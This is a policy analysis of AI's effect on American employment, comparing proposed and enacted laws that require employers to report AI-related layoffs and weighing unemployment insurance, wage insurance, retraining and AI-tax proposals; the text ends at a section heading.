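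Few workers say AI has cost them a job. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, and about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or advance at work. Across the labour force, 3% would be about five million people, a small share of the tens of millions American employers have laid off or dismissed since 2023. However, people do not always know why they lost a job, and the 3% does not include graduates who were never hired.

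### Forecasts

The most quoted prediction of heavy job losses came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.0% about 18 months later, which shows no sign of such a rise, but the forecast runs to 2030. Amodei knows more than outside economists about what his company is developing, but he also sells the product, and predicting that it will replace millions of workers helps advertise it.

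Banks and international organisations mostly expect a slower change. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2025 that AI would displace 6% to 7% of American workers over about a decade and raise unemployment by around half a percentage point while those workers found other jobs. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 large employers and forecast 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones worldwide by 2030. Those figures cover all causes, including ageing populations and the shift to clean energy, not just AI. The International Labour Organization calculated in 2025 that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and it expects AI to change most of those jobs rather than remove them.

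Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that firms will find it profitable to use AI for only about 5% of tasks within ten years, raising productivity by less than 1% in total. The estimate relies on experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. If newer models can do more tasks, or can do whole projects without supervision, both numbers would be much higher.

At the other extreme, some researchers expect AI to take over all work. The founders of Mechanize, a company set up in 2025, aim to automate the whole economy and think this would make people much richer. AI researchers as a group are less sure of the timing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, reported a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For full automation of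 every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that many of the answers were guesses that depended on the wording. The survey also predates most of the AI systems now in use.

The main disagreement is whether people will always do some tasks better or more cheaply than machines. If they will, the history of weaving is a fair guide, and displaced workers can move to those tasks, though perhaps slowly and for less money. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled both possibilities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks that machines can't yet do. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, wages collapse once machines reach it, and may start to fall earlier. New tasks don't help in that case, because machines can do those too.

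Employment data can give some warning of whether AI will fully automate jobs or only change the tasks within them. As long as AI only changes tasks, firms will probably keep their experienced staff, as they have so far. The forecasts of full automation imply that experienced workers in exposed jobs will start losing their jobs too, and that separations, which have been falling since 2022, will start to rise.

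## Requiring employers to report jobs lost to AI

Employers rarely record whether AI caused a job loss, so several legislators want to require them to report it. California Assembly staff who analysed one of these bills noted that companies increasingly cite AI when they cut jobs, but that the law did not require them to mention AI in the notices they must give before mass layoffs.

Measuring AI's effect on jobs also appeals to legislators who expect different results. Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who investigated licence plate cameras, introduced a reporting bill with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and said that AI was "already replacing American workers". Warner later introduced a second bill with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. A summary from Warner's office, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), describes AI as mainly changing jobs rather than eliminating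 them.

A reporting rule has to specify who reports, what event counts, how to decide whether AI caused it, who sees the report, and what happens to an employer that reports incorrectly. The three main federal bills differ widely on these points.

### Quarterly reports

Hawley and Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, S. 3108, in November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would report how many people they had laid off, had hired and were retraining because of AI, and how many jobs they had decided not to refill. The department would write rules on which private companies to include.

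The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would count a layoff if it is "substantially due to" AI taking over the person's work, but it does not define "substantially". The Department of Labor would publish the results and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of each quarter. It would have to set up confidentiality procedures for private companies but not for listed ones, so a listed company's numbers might appear on a government website.

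The bill has no penalty for a missing or inaccurate report. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but a company that sent no report, or underestimated its job losses in good faith, would face little risk of punishment.

Three members of the House, including Republican delegate James Moylan of Guam, introduced a version there in June 2026.

### Layoff notices and forecasts

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, S. 3339, would use the layoff notices that employers already give under the federal WARN Act. That law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before a large layoff. Proskauer's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* explains that a mass layoff generally means 500 people losing their jobs at one site, or 50 if they make up at least a third of the workforce there. Closing a site or a unit within it also generally requires notice if 50 people lose their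 jobs.

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025 with another Republican and two Democrats. The bill would apply when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff that already requires notice, according to the text in AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025). The employer would have to name the type of AI and how it used it, estimate the percentage of the job losses that AI caused, and describe any attempt to retrain people first. A good-faith estimate would satisfy the law, and the Labor Department would have 300 days to issue guidance on how to make one. The Great American AI Act, a broader federal package, uses the same "substantial factor" test, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*.

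Most of the PREPARE Act is about forecasting. The Labor Department would choose at least 15 occupations and publish a range for each one's employment two, four and eight years ahead. The range would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so if the forecasts are good, actual employment should fall inside it about 60% of the time. The department would later score each forecast against what happened and a simple benchmark, such as extending the past trend. A separate pilot would track which jobs people move to when they leave an occupation affected by AI. The bill would authorise $53.5 million in total, according to the figures in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*.

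Scored forecasts would be useful because most predictions about AI and jobs are too vague for anyone to check. But the bill tells forecasters to leave out recessions, wars and pandemics, and the department would have to adjust its scores if one of these distorted the results. It would then have to decide how much of a fall in employment to blame on a recession, for example, which is the same problem employers would face with their layoffs.

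The PREPARE Act has got further than the other two bills. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it on 29 July 2026, according to the *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers* (2026). All three will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

### Voluntary data from AI companies

Under Warner and Budd's Workforce Transparency Act, S. 4476, AI companies and their business customers could choose to give the Labor Department aggregate data on how people use AI, by type of task, place and age group. The bill would not count layoffs. Its data would resemble the Anthropic Economic Index but come from more companies.

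The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would bar submissions that identify a person or an employer, and require a delay of at least 91 days. Agencies could not hold a company's decision not to take part against it. The department could seek a court order against a participant that knowingly misrepresented its data, but could not fine it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed California's SB 947, supports the bill, according to Senator Budd's office (2026).

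Companies have little reason to lie in a voluntary scheme, but those with awkward figures can choose not to report. The bill also calls for the department to develop public data that combine age with occupation. This may be its most useful provision, because the best-known evidence on young workers in jobs exposed to AI currently comes from a private payroll company.

### State layoff notices

New York, California and Connecticut have already added AI to their layoff notices. New York was the first, and since March 2025 its form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to the National Law Review. Employers that tick the box must name the technology. New York requires 90 days' notice, and its rules cover some layoffs of as few as 25 people (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to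 Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*).

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology. Employers must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the layoff notice and list how many people they are laying off for this reason, their occupations, the functions they will automate and the type of technology. The state will publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the bill left the notice period and penalties unchanged, so an employer that fails to give the required notice can owe up to $500 a day. The bill sets no start date, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, though Newsweek gives July 2027.

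The first drafts of SB 951, available in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), went much further. Employers would have had to give 90 days' notice before displacing 25 workers, or a quarter of the workforce if that was fewer. Displaced workers would have had first chance at other jobs in the company. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a type of job because of AI.

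The last of these would have been the most useful for measurement, since firms seem to be responding to AI mainly by hiring fewer people. Legislators replaced it with a single state report on AI and hiring, due by 1 January 2028. The report must include at least one of four items, one of which is a summary of existing research, so the state could comply without collecting new data.

A Connecticut law that took effect in October requires employers to say in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

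New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026. The bill would require annual reports from listed companies and from businesses with more than 50 employees. They would have to estimate how many people they had displaced or hired, and how many hours they had cut or added, "in whole or in part" because of AI, along with the jobs they chose not to refill. A business that did not report could owe up to $500 a day but would have 90 days to comply, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

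| | Clarity Act | PREPARE Act | Workforce Transparency Act | California SB 951 | New York form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In committee | Subcommittee hearing held | In committee | Signed | In use |
| Who reports | Listed companies, federal agencies, some private companies | Employers giving a federal layoff notice | AI companies and customers that volunteer | Employers giving a state layoff notice | Employers giving a state layoff notice |
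| AI's role | "Substantially due to" | "Substantial factor", plus a percentage | Not asked | "In whole or in substantial part" | Contributed to the layoffs |
| Covers jobs left unfilled | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Who sees the answer | The public | Workers, state and local officials | The public, as merged data | Workers and officials, with a public summary | State officials |
| Wrong or missing answer | No penalty in the bill | Good-faith estimate is enough | Court order for deliberate misrepresentation | Up to $500 a day for failing to give notice | Unclear |

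### One layoff with three causes

Suppose a listed company has 260 people at one site. Of these, 250 process insurance claims, each handling ten a day, and the other ten are preparing to open a new office. The company buys AI tools that let each claims worker handle 12.5 a day. It also loses a client that sent it a fifth of its claims, and higher interest rates make the new office too expensive. It now has 2,000 claims a day, needs 160 people to process them, and lays off the other 100.

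The ten people working on the new office lost their jobs because of interest rates. The other 90 layoffs are harder to attribute. If the company had bought the tools and kept the client, it would have needed 200 claims workers, so AI would have eliminated 50 jobs. If it had lost the client first, it would already have needed only 200, and the tools would have eliminated 40 more. AI's share of the 100 layoffs is therefore 50% or 40%, depending on which change the company counts first, and neither answer is wrong. The company could also argue that it bought the tools only because losing the client forced it to save money, and attribute all 90 layoffs to that loss.

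This example is much easier than a real case because the company knows exactly how much faster the tools made its staff. It shows what each rule would produce even with perfect information:

| Rule | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Clarity Act | Probably 40 or 50 layoffs, but it could defend 0 or 90 |
| PREPARE Act | AI was a substantial factor, responsible for about 40% or 50% of the losses |
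| Workforce Transparency Act | Nothing about the layoffs |
| California SB 951 | A technology displacement, with the number of people, their work and the type of AI |
| New York form | A tick and the name of the tool |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Up to 90 people displaced "in whole or in part" by AI |
| Connecticut notice | The layoffs are connected to AI |

Small changes in wording can greatly change how many layoffs employers must report. In June, California's bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or other automated technology, according to an attorney analysis by Thomson Reuters (2026). Under that version, the company could have left AI out because it had also lost a client. Almost any employer can find a second cause, so the rule would have covered very few layoffs. New York's "in part" wording covers too many, since it would count all 90 people even if the tools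 had saved the company only a few minutes a day.

The Clarity Act also requires a count of individuals, but the claims workers all did the same work, so nobody can say which of them lost their jobs to AI. The PREPARE Act's percentage suits a case like this better.

If the site had employed 400 people, the 100 layoffs would have been a quarter of its workforce, and the company would usually owe no notice under federal or New York law. It would still owe notice in California, where 50 layoffs are enough at a site with at least 75 workers. If the company had instead let the 90 claims workers leave over two years without replacing them, no layoff notice would record the lost jobs. The Clarity Act would include those jobs, but only because somebody had recently held them. Neither the Act nor layoff notices would include jobs that a growing company would otherwise have created.

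### The Challenger count

The best-known figures on AI layoffs come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 by the same point in 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI.

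The count is good evidence that employers cite AI more often than they used to, and in more industries. It is much weaker evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced. The 21% is a share of about 680,000 announced cuts, while American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. The cuts blamed on AI are therefore less than 1% of all layoffs and dismissals. Some announced cuts never happen, and a company can announce cuts because it expects AI to do the work later, before it knows whether the tools are good enough.

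Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. A chief executive who hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. A company that sells AI has an even stronger reason to do this, since attributing its own layoffs to AI advertises the product. But Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a digest of a *WIRED* article, points out that replacing people with software can damage a company's reputation. It can also provoke unions and politicians. The same company might therefore talk about AI to its shareholders and leave it out of a notice to its staff.

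New York's results fit that pattern. More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in the first year or so after the state added its question, and none ticked the box. Giella reported in December 2026 that the count was still zero. The question covers any kind of automation, so zero is hard to believe. Some employers may not know whether automation caused their layoffs, because reorganising a company around new technology can take years. Others may have left the box empty to avoid the further question that follows a tick. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Newsweek that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

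Neither source gives a reliable number, and nobody can correct the Challenger count by a fixed amount, because some employers exaggerate AI's role and others hide it. A better test would be to follow the companies that blamed AI. A company's explanation was probably true if it handles the same amount of work a year later with fewer people, and probably false if its sales have collapsed or it has rehired for the same jobs.

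### What employers object to

Business groups mostly object to cost and uncertainty. When Hochul proposed the New York question, Littler's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* complained that employers had no guidance on how to answer or how the state would use the information. In *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, calls the state's annual reporting bill the most expansive of its kind in the country. State Senator George Borrello, a Republican, called the bill "very onerous" and questioned how a business could know AI's effect on its workforce, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026).

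The paperwork complaint is weak for large companies, which already track every hire and dismissal. Borrello's question is harder to answer, as the example of the claims company shows. Adding up thousands of guesses would produce an official statistic that politicians would quote and that would look much more precise than it was.

GovAI, a research organisation, raises similar doubts in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews six bills introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026, including the Clarity and PREPARE Acts. The others mostly concern training, apart from one that would set up a commission. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs. It also doubts that the training schemes could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came faster than those of earlier technologies.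 It considers the bills useful first steps, but wants Congress to improve measurement further, strengthen unemployment insurance and plan for much more drastic changes.

Legislators could avoid much of the attribution problem by asking employers for facts instead of the causes of job losses. A company knows what AI it bought, which tasks it moved to it and how many people it employs in each occupation. Statisticians could then compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, which would separate AI's effect from that of interest rates better than any single employer can. The PREPARE Act's new questions for government surveys come closest to this. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that buy AI differ from those that don't, and it would take longer than a quarterly count. It also wouldn't help workers who receive a layoff notice decide whether to look for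 the same kind of job again. A plain statement of which tasks the company is automating, as California now requires, is more useful to them than a percentage.

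## Unemployment benefits, wage insurance and retraining

Americans who lose a job rely mainly on unemployment insurance, which Congress created in 1935. Some AI proposals would make it more generous, and others would add other help, such as topping up the pay of people who take lower-wage jobs or paying for training. Economists have tested most of these ideas on people who lost jobs to imports or recessions, with mixed results.

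### Who gets unemployment benefits now

Each state runs its own programme within federal rules and funds it with a tax on employers. To qualify, people must have earned enough as employees, usually over four of the last five completed quarters. They must also have lost their job through no fault of their own and be looking for another. The benefit is usually about half of the old wage, up to a maximum that in 2025 was $235 a week in Mississippi and more than $1,000 in Washington state. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida pays for only 12 when unemployment is low, and at most $275 a week.

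Unemployment benefits cover only about three in ten unemployed people, according to Andrew Stettner of the Century Foundation, a think tank, whom Senator Michael Bennet's office quoted in 2025. Some of the others quit, used up their benefits or never applied. A graduate looking for a first job usually hasn't earned enough to qualify, and a freelance translator is a contractor, not an employee. The system therefore misses many of the people AI seems to have affected first.

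In a recession, a state can pay 13 more weeks of benefits, or 20 in some cases, once its unemployment passes a set level. Usually, unemployment must also be higher than in the previous two years, so if it rises sharply and then stays high, the extra weeks can stop while jobs are still scarce.

### Senator Wyden's bill

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft bill on 23 October 2026 that would change most of this. It has three Democratic cosponsors, including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

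The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to meet minimum standards for unemployment benefits by 2028. Benefits would last at least 26 weeks and replace at least 75% of a person's average weekly pay in their highest-paid recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage.

Suppose a claims processor in Florida loses a job that paid $1,500 a week. She can now get at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300 in total. The bill would replace 75% of her pay, or $1,125 a week, but if the state's average wage were $1,200, Florida could cap her benefit at $800. She would then get at least $20,800 over 26 weeks. A colleague who earned $800 a week would get the full 75%, or $600 a week.

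The bill would also cover more people. States would have to count a person's most recent quarter of work if that person would not otherwise qualify, and could not refuse people just because they want part-time work of at least 20 hours a week. People outside the system, including gig workers, could get a separate "jobseeker's allowance". In an earlier version of the bill, described by the Senate Finance Committee (2023), the allowance was $250 a week and was open to self-employed people and those entering the labour market, which would include new graduates.

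A new programme, Transition Wages, would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. They could get up to 26 more weeks of support, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026), which also cites a Roll Call report that the support could last up to two years. A pilot scheme would help with tuition.

### How many job losses would extend benefits

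The bill would also lengthen benefits as unemployment rises. Blake reports that they could last 52 weeks once the rate reached 8.5%. The bill builds on an earlier Wyden bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), which sets out the intermediate steps. The earlier bill would add the 52 weeks to the regular 26, for a total of 78. Its trigger is the three-month average unemployment rate, either in the state or nationwide.

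The last column below shows how many more people would have to be unemployed to reach each step from November's rate of 4.0%, in a labour force of about 170 million:

| Three-month average rate | Extra weeks of benefits | Total weeks | More people unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 | 2.6 million |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 | 4.3 million |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 | 6.0 million |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 | 7.7 million |

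A separate trigger depends on how fast unemployment rises. If the average national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year, which would take about 850,000 more unemployed people, everyone would become eligible for 13 extra weeks of benefits. If the rate had also reached 5.5%, these 13 weeks would come on top of those in the table.

Five million more unemployed people would raise the unemployment rate from 4.0% to 6.9%. This would activate the second step but not the top one, so benefits would last 52 weeks, or 65 if the rate rose fast enough to meet the speed trigger too. The three-month average would delay the extension slightly, but this would matter little because most people would still be on their first 26 weeks.

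But some of the five million people losing their jobs might stop looking for work, and the official unemployment rate wouldn't count them. If a million did, the rate would be only 6.4%, and the table would give those still looking 13 extra weeks of benefits instead of 26.

Job losses confined to a few occupations probably wouldn't set off any of these triggers. The United States has about 2.8 million customer service representatives. If AI replaced a quarter of them and none found other work, unemployment would rise by only 0.4 points, to 4.4%. They would get the regular 26 weeks of benefits, no matter how little demand remained for their skills. A state could reach the 5.5% trigger if the call centres were concentrated there, but a single town could not. The triggers are designed for recessions, when people in most occupations struggle to find work at the same time. The Transition Wages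 programme matters more when a single occupation declines, because it depends on why a person lost the job.

### The case against longer benefits

Critics argue that more generous benefits discourage people from taking jobs. Someone receiving $600 a week in benefits would gain only $50 a week before tax by accepting a job that paid $650, and might reasonably wait for a better one.

There is good evidence that people do wait longer. *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (2018), by Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas, compares people who claimed benefits in Missouri just before and just after the state cut the maximum length by 16 weeks in 2011. For each month of benefits removed, people spent about two weeks less on benefits and returned to work about a week sooner. If this held for the 26 extra weeks in the second step, people who could use them would be out of work for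 about six weeks longer on average.

Economists disagree about how extending unemployment benefits affects total employment. Marcus Hagedorn, Iourii Manovskii and Kurt Mitman compared neighbouring counties in different states after Congress ended the recession-era benefit extensions in December 2013, and estimated that the cut led about two million people to find work in 2014. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis used errors in early unemployment data, which had given some states longer benefits than their true unemployment rates justified. They found that extending benefits during the Great Recession raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. The second method seems more convincing because the errors were close to random, while neighbouring counties could have differed for other reasons.

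A longer search can also be worthwhile. Raj Chetty estimated in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity* (2008) that about 60% of the effect of benefits on time out of work comes from people who would otherwise run out of money and have to take whatever job they could get.

The Trump administration has proposed a rule that would make unemployment benefits harder to get by requiring claimants to search for more jobs each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026). Wyden's draft has little chance of passing this year, and the president could veto a new version even once Democrats control Congress.

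### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when a person finds work, even if the new job pays much less. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their firms shrank were still earning about 25% less several years later than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Someone whose occupation is disappearing may face a similar loss because employers will no longer pay for much of what they know.

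Wage insurance covers part of that gap for a limited time. The main American version was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost jobs to imports or to production moving abroad. People aged 50 or over who took a new job paying up to $50,000 could receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $52,000 to $40,000 would receive $6,000 a year and reach the limit after 20 months.

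In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after reaching the qualifying age. Those who qualified were more likely to be working over the next two years and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they returned to work sooner. The programme paid for itself through higher taxes and lower spending on other benefits. An earlier Canadian experiment randomly offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years. The offer increased the share who found full-time work within six months by only about four percentage points.

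These results suggest that wage insurance is a cheap way to help people change occupations, provided that other jobs exist. It avoids the main criticism of unemployment benefits because it pays people only if they work. But it does nothing for people who can't find a job, or for new graduates, who have no previous wage to insure. It may also encourage some people to accept poor jobs too quickly.

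### What retraining has achieved

Trade Adjustment Assistance also paid for training and provided income support during it, which makes it the closest American precedent for Transition Wages. Two major evaluations of the program reached opposite conclusions.

The research company Mathematica and its partners matched participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants earned less, at first because they were training instead of working, and had still not caught up after four years. In their synthesis, Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet (2012) estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

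Hyman reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Workers applied to the programme in groups, and a government investigator decided whether trade had caused their layoffs. Some investigators approved more applications than others, and cases were assigned almost at random. Hyman used this variation to compare groups and found that workers whose group won approval earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. Their yearly advantage shrank over time and disappeared by the tenth year.

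Hyman's study deserves more weight, since Mathematica's participants may have chosen training because their prospects were worse in ways that matching could not detect. It also followed people for longer, which matters because workers often lose a year or two of wages to training before it pays off. But the gains it found faded, and a skill that stays valuable for a decade in a normal economy might lose its value sooner if AI keeps improving.

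Ordinary federal job training has a weaker record. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues ran an experiment in 28 randomly chosen areas, offering some jobseekers staff help with their job search and others the same help plus money for training. After 30 months, the offer of training money had not increased earnings. The choice of course seems to matter. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that a year at community college raised displaced workers' earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women, with larger gains from technical courses.

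The best results come from *sector-based* programmes, which train people for jobs in one industry, chosen because local employers are hiring. These programmes also screen applicants and help them find work. In three randomised evaluations, all the programmes served mainly people on low incomes:

- *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* (Maguire and colleagues, 2010) tested three programmes. Participants earned about $4,500, or 18%, more than the control group over two years.
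- The WorkAdvance trial, with about 2,600 people and four training providers, raised earnings by 14% in the second year. The provider Per Scholas, which trained New Yorkers for IT support jobs, had the largest effect.
- Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of training and a six-month internship. Soon after the programme ended, participants were earning 53% more than the control group. It cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid more than half.

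Year Up is the most relevant programme to AI's effect on young workers because its internship gives them the experience that firms now seem to prefer. But Year Up, Per Scholas and similar programmes are selective, so a national version would have to accept people who are less likely to benefit and find many more employers willing to hire them. IT support is also much more exposed to AI now than when Per Scholas trained people for it. A sector programme works only if it can predict which jobs will last, and that is hard for the occupations that AI is changing fastest.

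### A tax credit for AI training

Many recent bills in Congress on AI and jobs focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). One is the AI Workforce Training Act, H.R. 7576, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler. It would give companies a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on training staff to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee. Google has endorsed the bill, according to Wall's *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*. Google also sells AI tools that the trained staff might use.

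The credit would help people who still have jobs and might help some of them stay employed. Its main weakness is that it would also pay companies for training they had already planned. A company that already spends $1,000 each on 10,000 employees would receive $3 million without training anyone else.

Dutch evidence suggests that training subsidies can waste a lot of money on training that employers would have provided anyway. The Netherlands once gave employers an extra tax deduction for training workers over 40. Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek found in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training* (2004) that workers just over 40 received 15% to 20% more training than those just under 40, but mostly because firms had delayed training until workers turned 40. Congress could reduce the waste by paying only for increases in a company's training budget, though increases are harder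 to verify.

### Help for everyone, or only for people displaced by AI

The proposals differ on whom they help and on whether they need a new programme:

| | Existing programmes | New programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone without work | Minimum standards for unemployment insurance | Jobseeker's allowance, temporary public jobs |
| Only people displaced by AI | Trade Adjustment Assistance, if Congress reopened it and extended it to AI | Transition Wages |

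A bill from Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, would create temporary jobs for the two million long-term unemployed Americans, according to Brown (2026) in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*.

The argument for an AI-only programme is that it costs less and concentrates help on people whose skills have lost value. A cook whose restaurant closes can usually look for another job as a cook, but a translator replaced by AI may have to change occupation. Such a programme might also be easier to defend to voters, because the government would be compensating people for a change that benefits everyone else.

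The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favours strengthening unemployment insurance for everyone over creating a separate programme for AI. It warns that a separate programme would struggle with eligibility rules and funding, and that Congress might fail to renew it. Trade Adjustment Assistance had all of these problems. Whether a group of workers got help depended partly on which investigator handled its case. AI would be harder to identify as a cause of job loss than imports, which customs records track. Few people received help. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, calculated that government payments to individuals rose by about $58 per person for every extra $1,000 per worker in a local area's exposure to Chinese imports. Trade Adjustment Assistance provided about 23 cents of that. Congress let the programme lapse, and it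 stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022.

The case for general support is stronger, mainly because no one has to decide what caused each layoff. But it would cost more, because most of the money would go to people whose job losses had nothing to do with AI. Wage insurance could reduce this cost without asking about causes. If it were open to anyone who had held a job for several years, been laid off and taken a worse-paid one, it would reach most people whose skills had lost value, whether because of AI, imports or something else. Graduates and freelancers would still need a jobseeker's allowance.

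The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that uncertainty about AI's effects is no excuse for failing to help workers now. General support fits that argument because it would be useful even if AI displaced few people. But the centre also thinks unemployment insurance has limits, and Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require other policies.

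Unemployment insurance is designed on the assumption that most people will find another job within a year or so. Regular benefits are funded by a tax on employers' payrolls, so if AI permanently reduced the number of employees, revenue would fall as claims rose. Several Democrats therefore want to tax AI itself. A bill that Senator Mark Kelly's office published in September would use a tax on large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net, and one from Representative Greg Casar would tax AI tokens to create jobs in construction and care, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

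## Taxing AI and paying out the proceeds

Taxes on labour, mainly income and payroll taxes, provide about three-quarters of US federal revenue, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University survey of proposals. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of companies, the government will collect less, because US law taxes capital more lightly. In the worst case in a Windfall Trust report, job displacement cuts tax revenue in developed countries by 15%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would not currently make up the difference, because they are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax.

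Some proposals to tax AI aim to slow automation as well as raise money. Others would share the gains but let companies automate as fast as they like.

### Casar's tax on tokens

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) in the U.S. Congress on 6 August 2026. It would tax companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them. Each company would owe either 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is larger. A company that sells its tokens at the market price would pay the 3%. The token amount would be larger only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times what the company earned from them, for example because it gives a lot of use away. In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that using the larger amount stops companies from gaming the tax by redefining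 a token.

The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they increase as unemployment rises above that. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, specifies U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. This makes the trigger better than one based on the headline rate, but U-4 rises in any recession, whatever the cause.

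All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, modelled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of people in the 1930s. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The jobs would provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

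At the starting rate of 3%, every $100 billion of AI sales would raise $3 billion. If each job cost $75,000 a year in pay, benefits and materials, that would pay for 40,000 jobs. Employing a million people would cost $75 billion, which would require either a 75% tax on the same sales or $2.5 trillion of sales at 3%. The programme could therefore offset mass unemployment only if the tax rate or AI sales rose greatly. Casar argues in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that it is better to have the system ready before a crisis, even if the crisis never comes.

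### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

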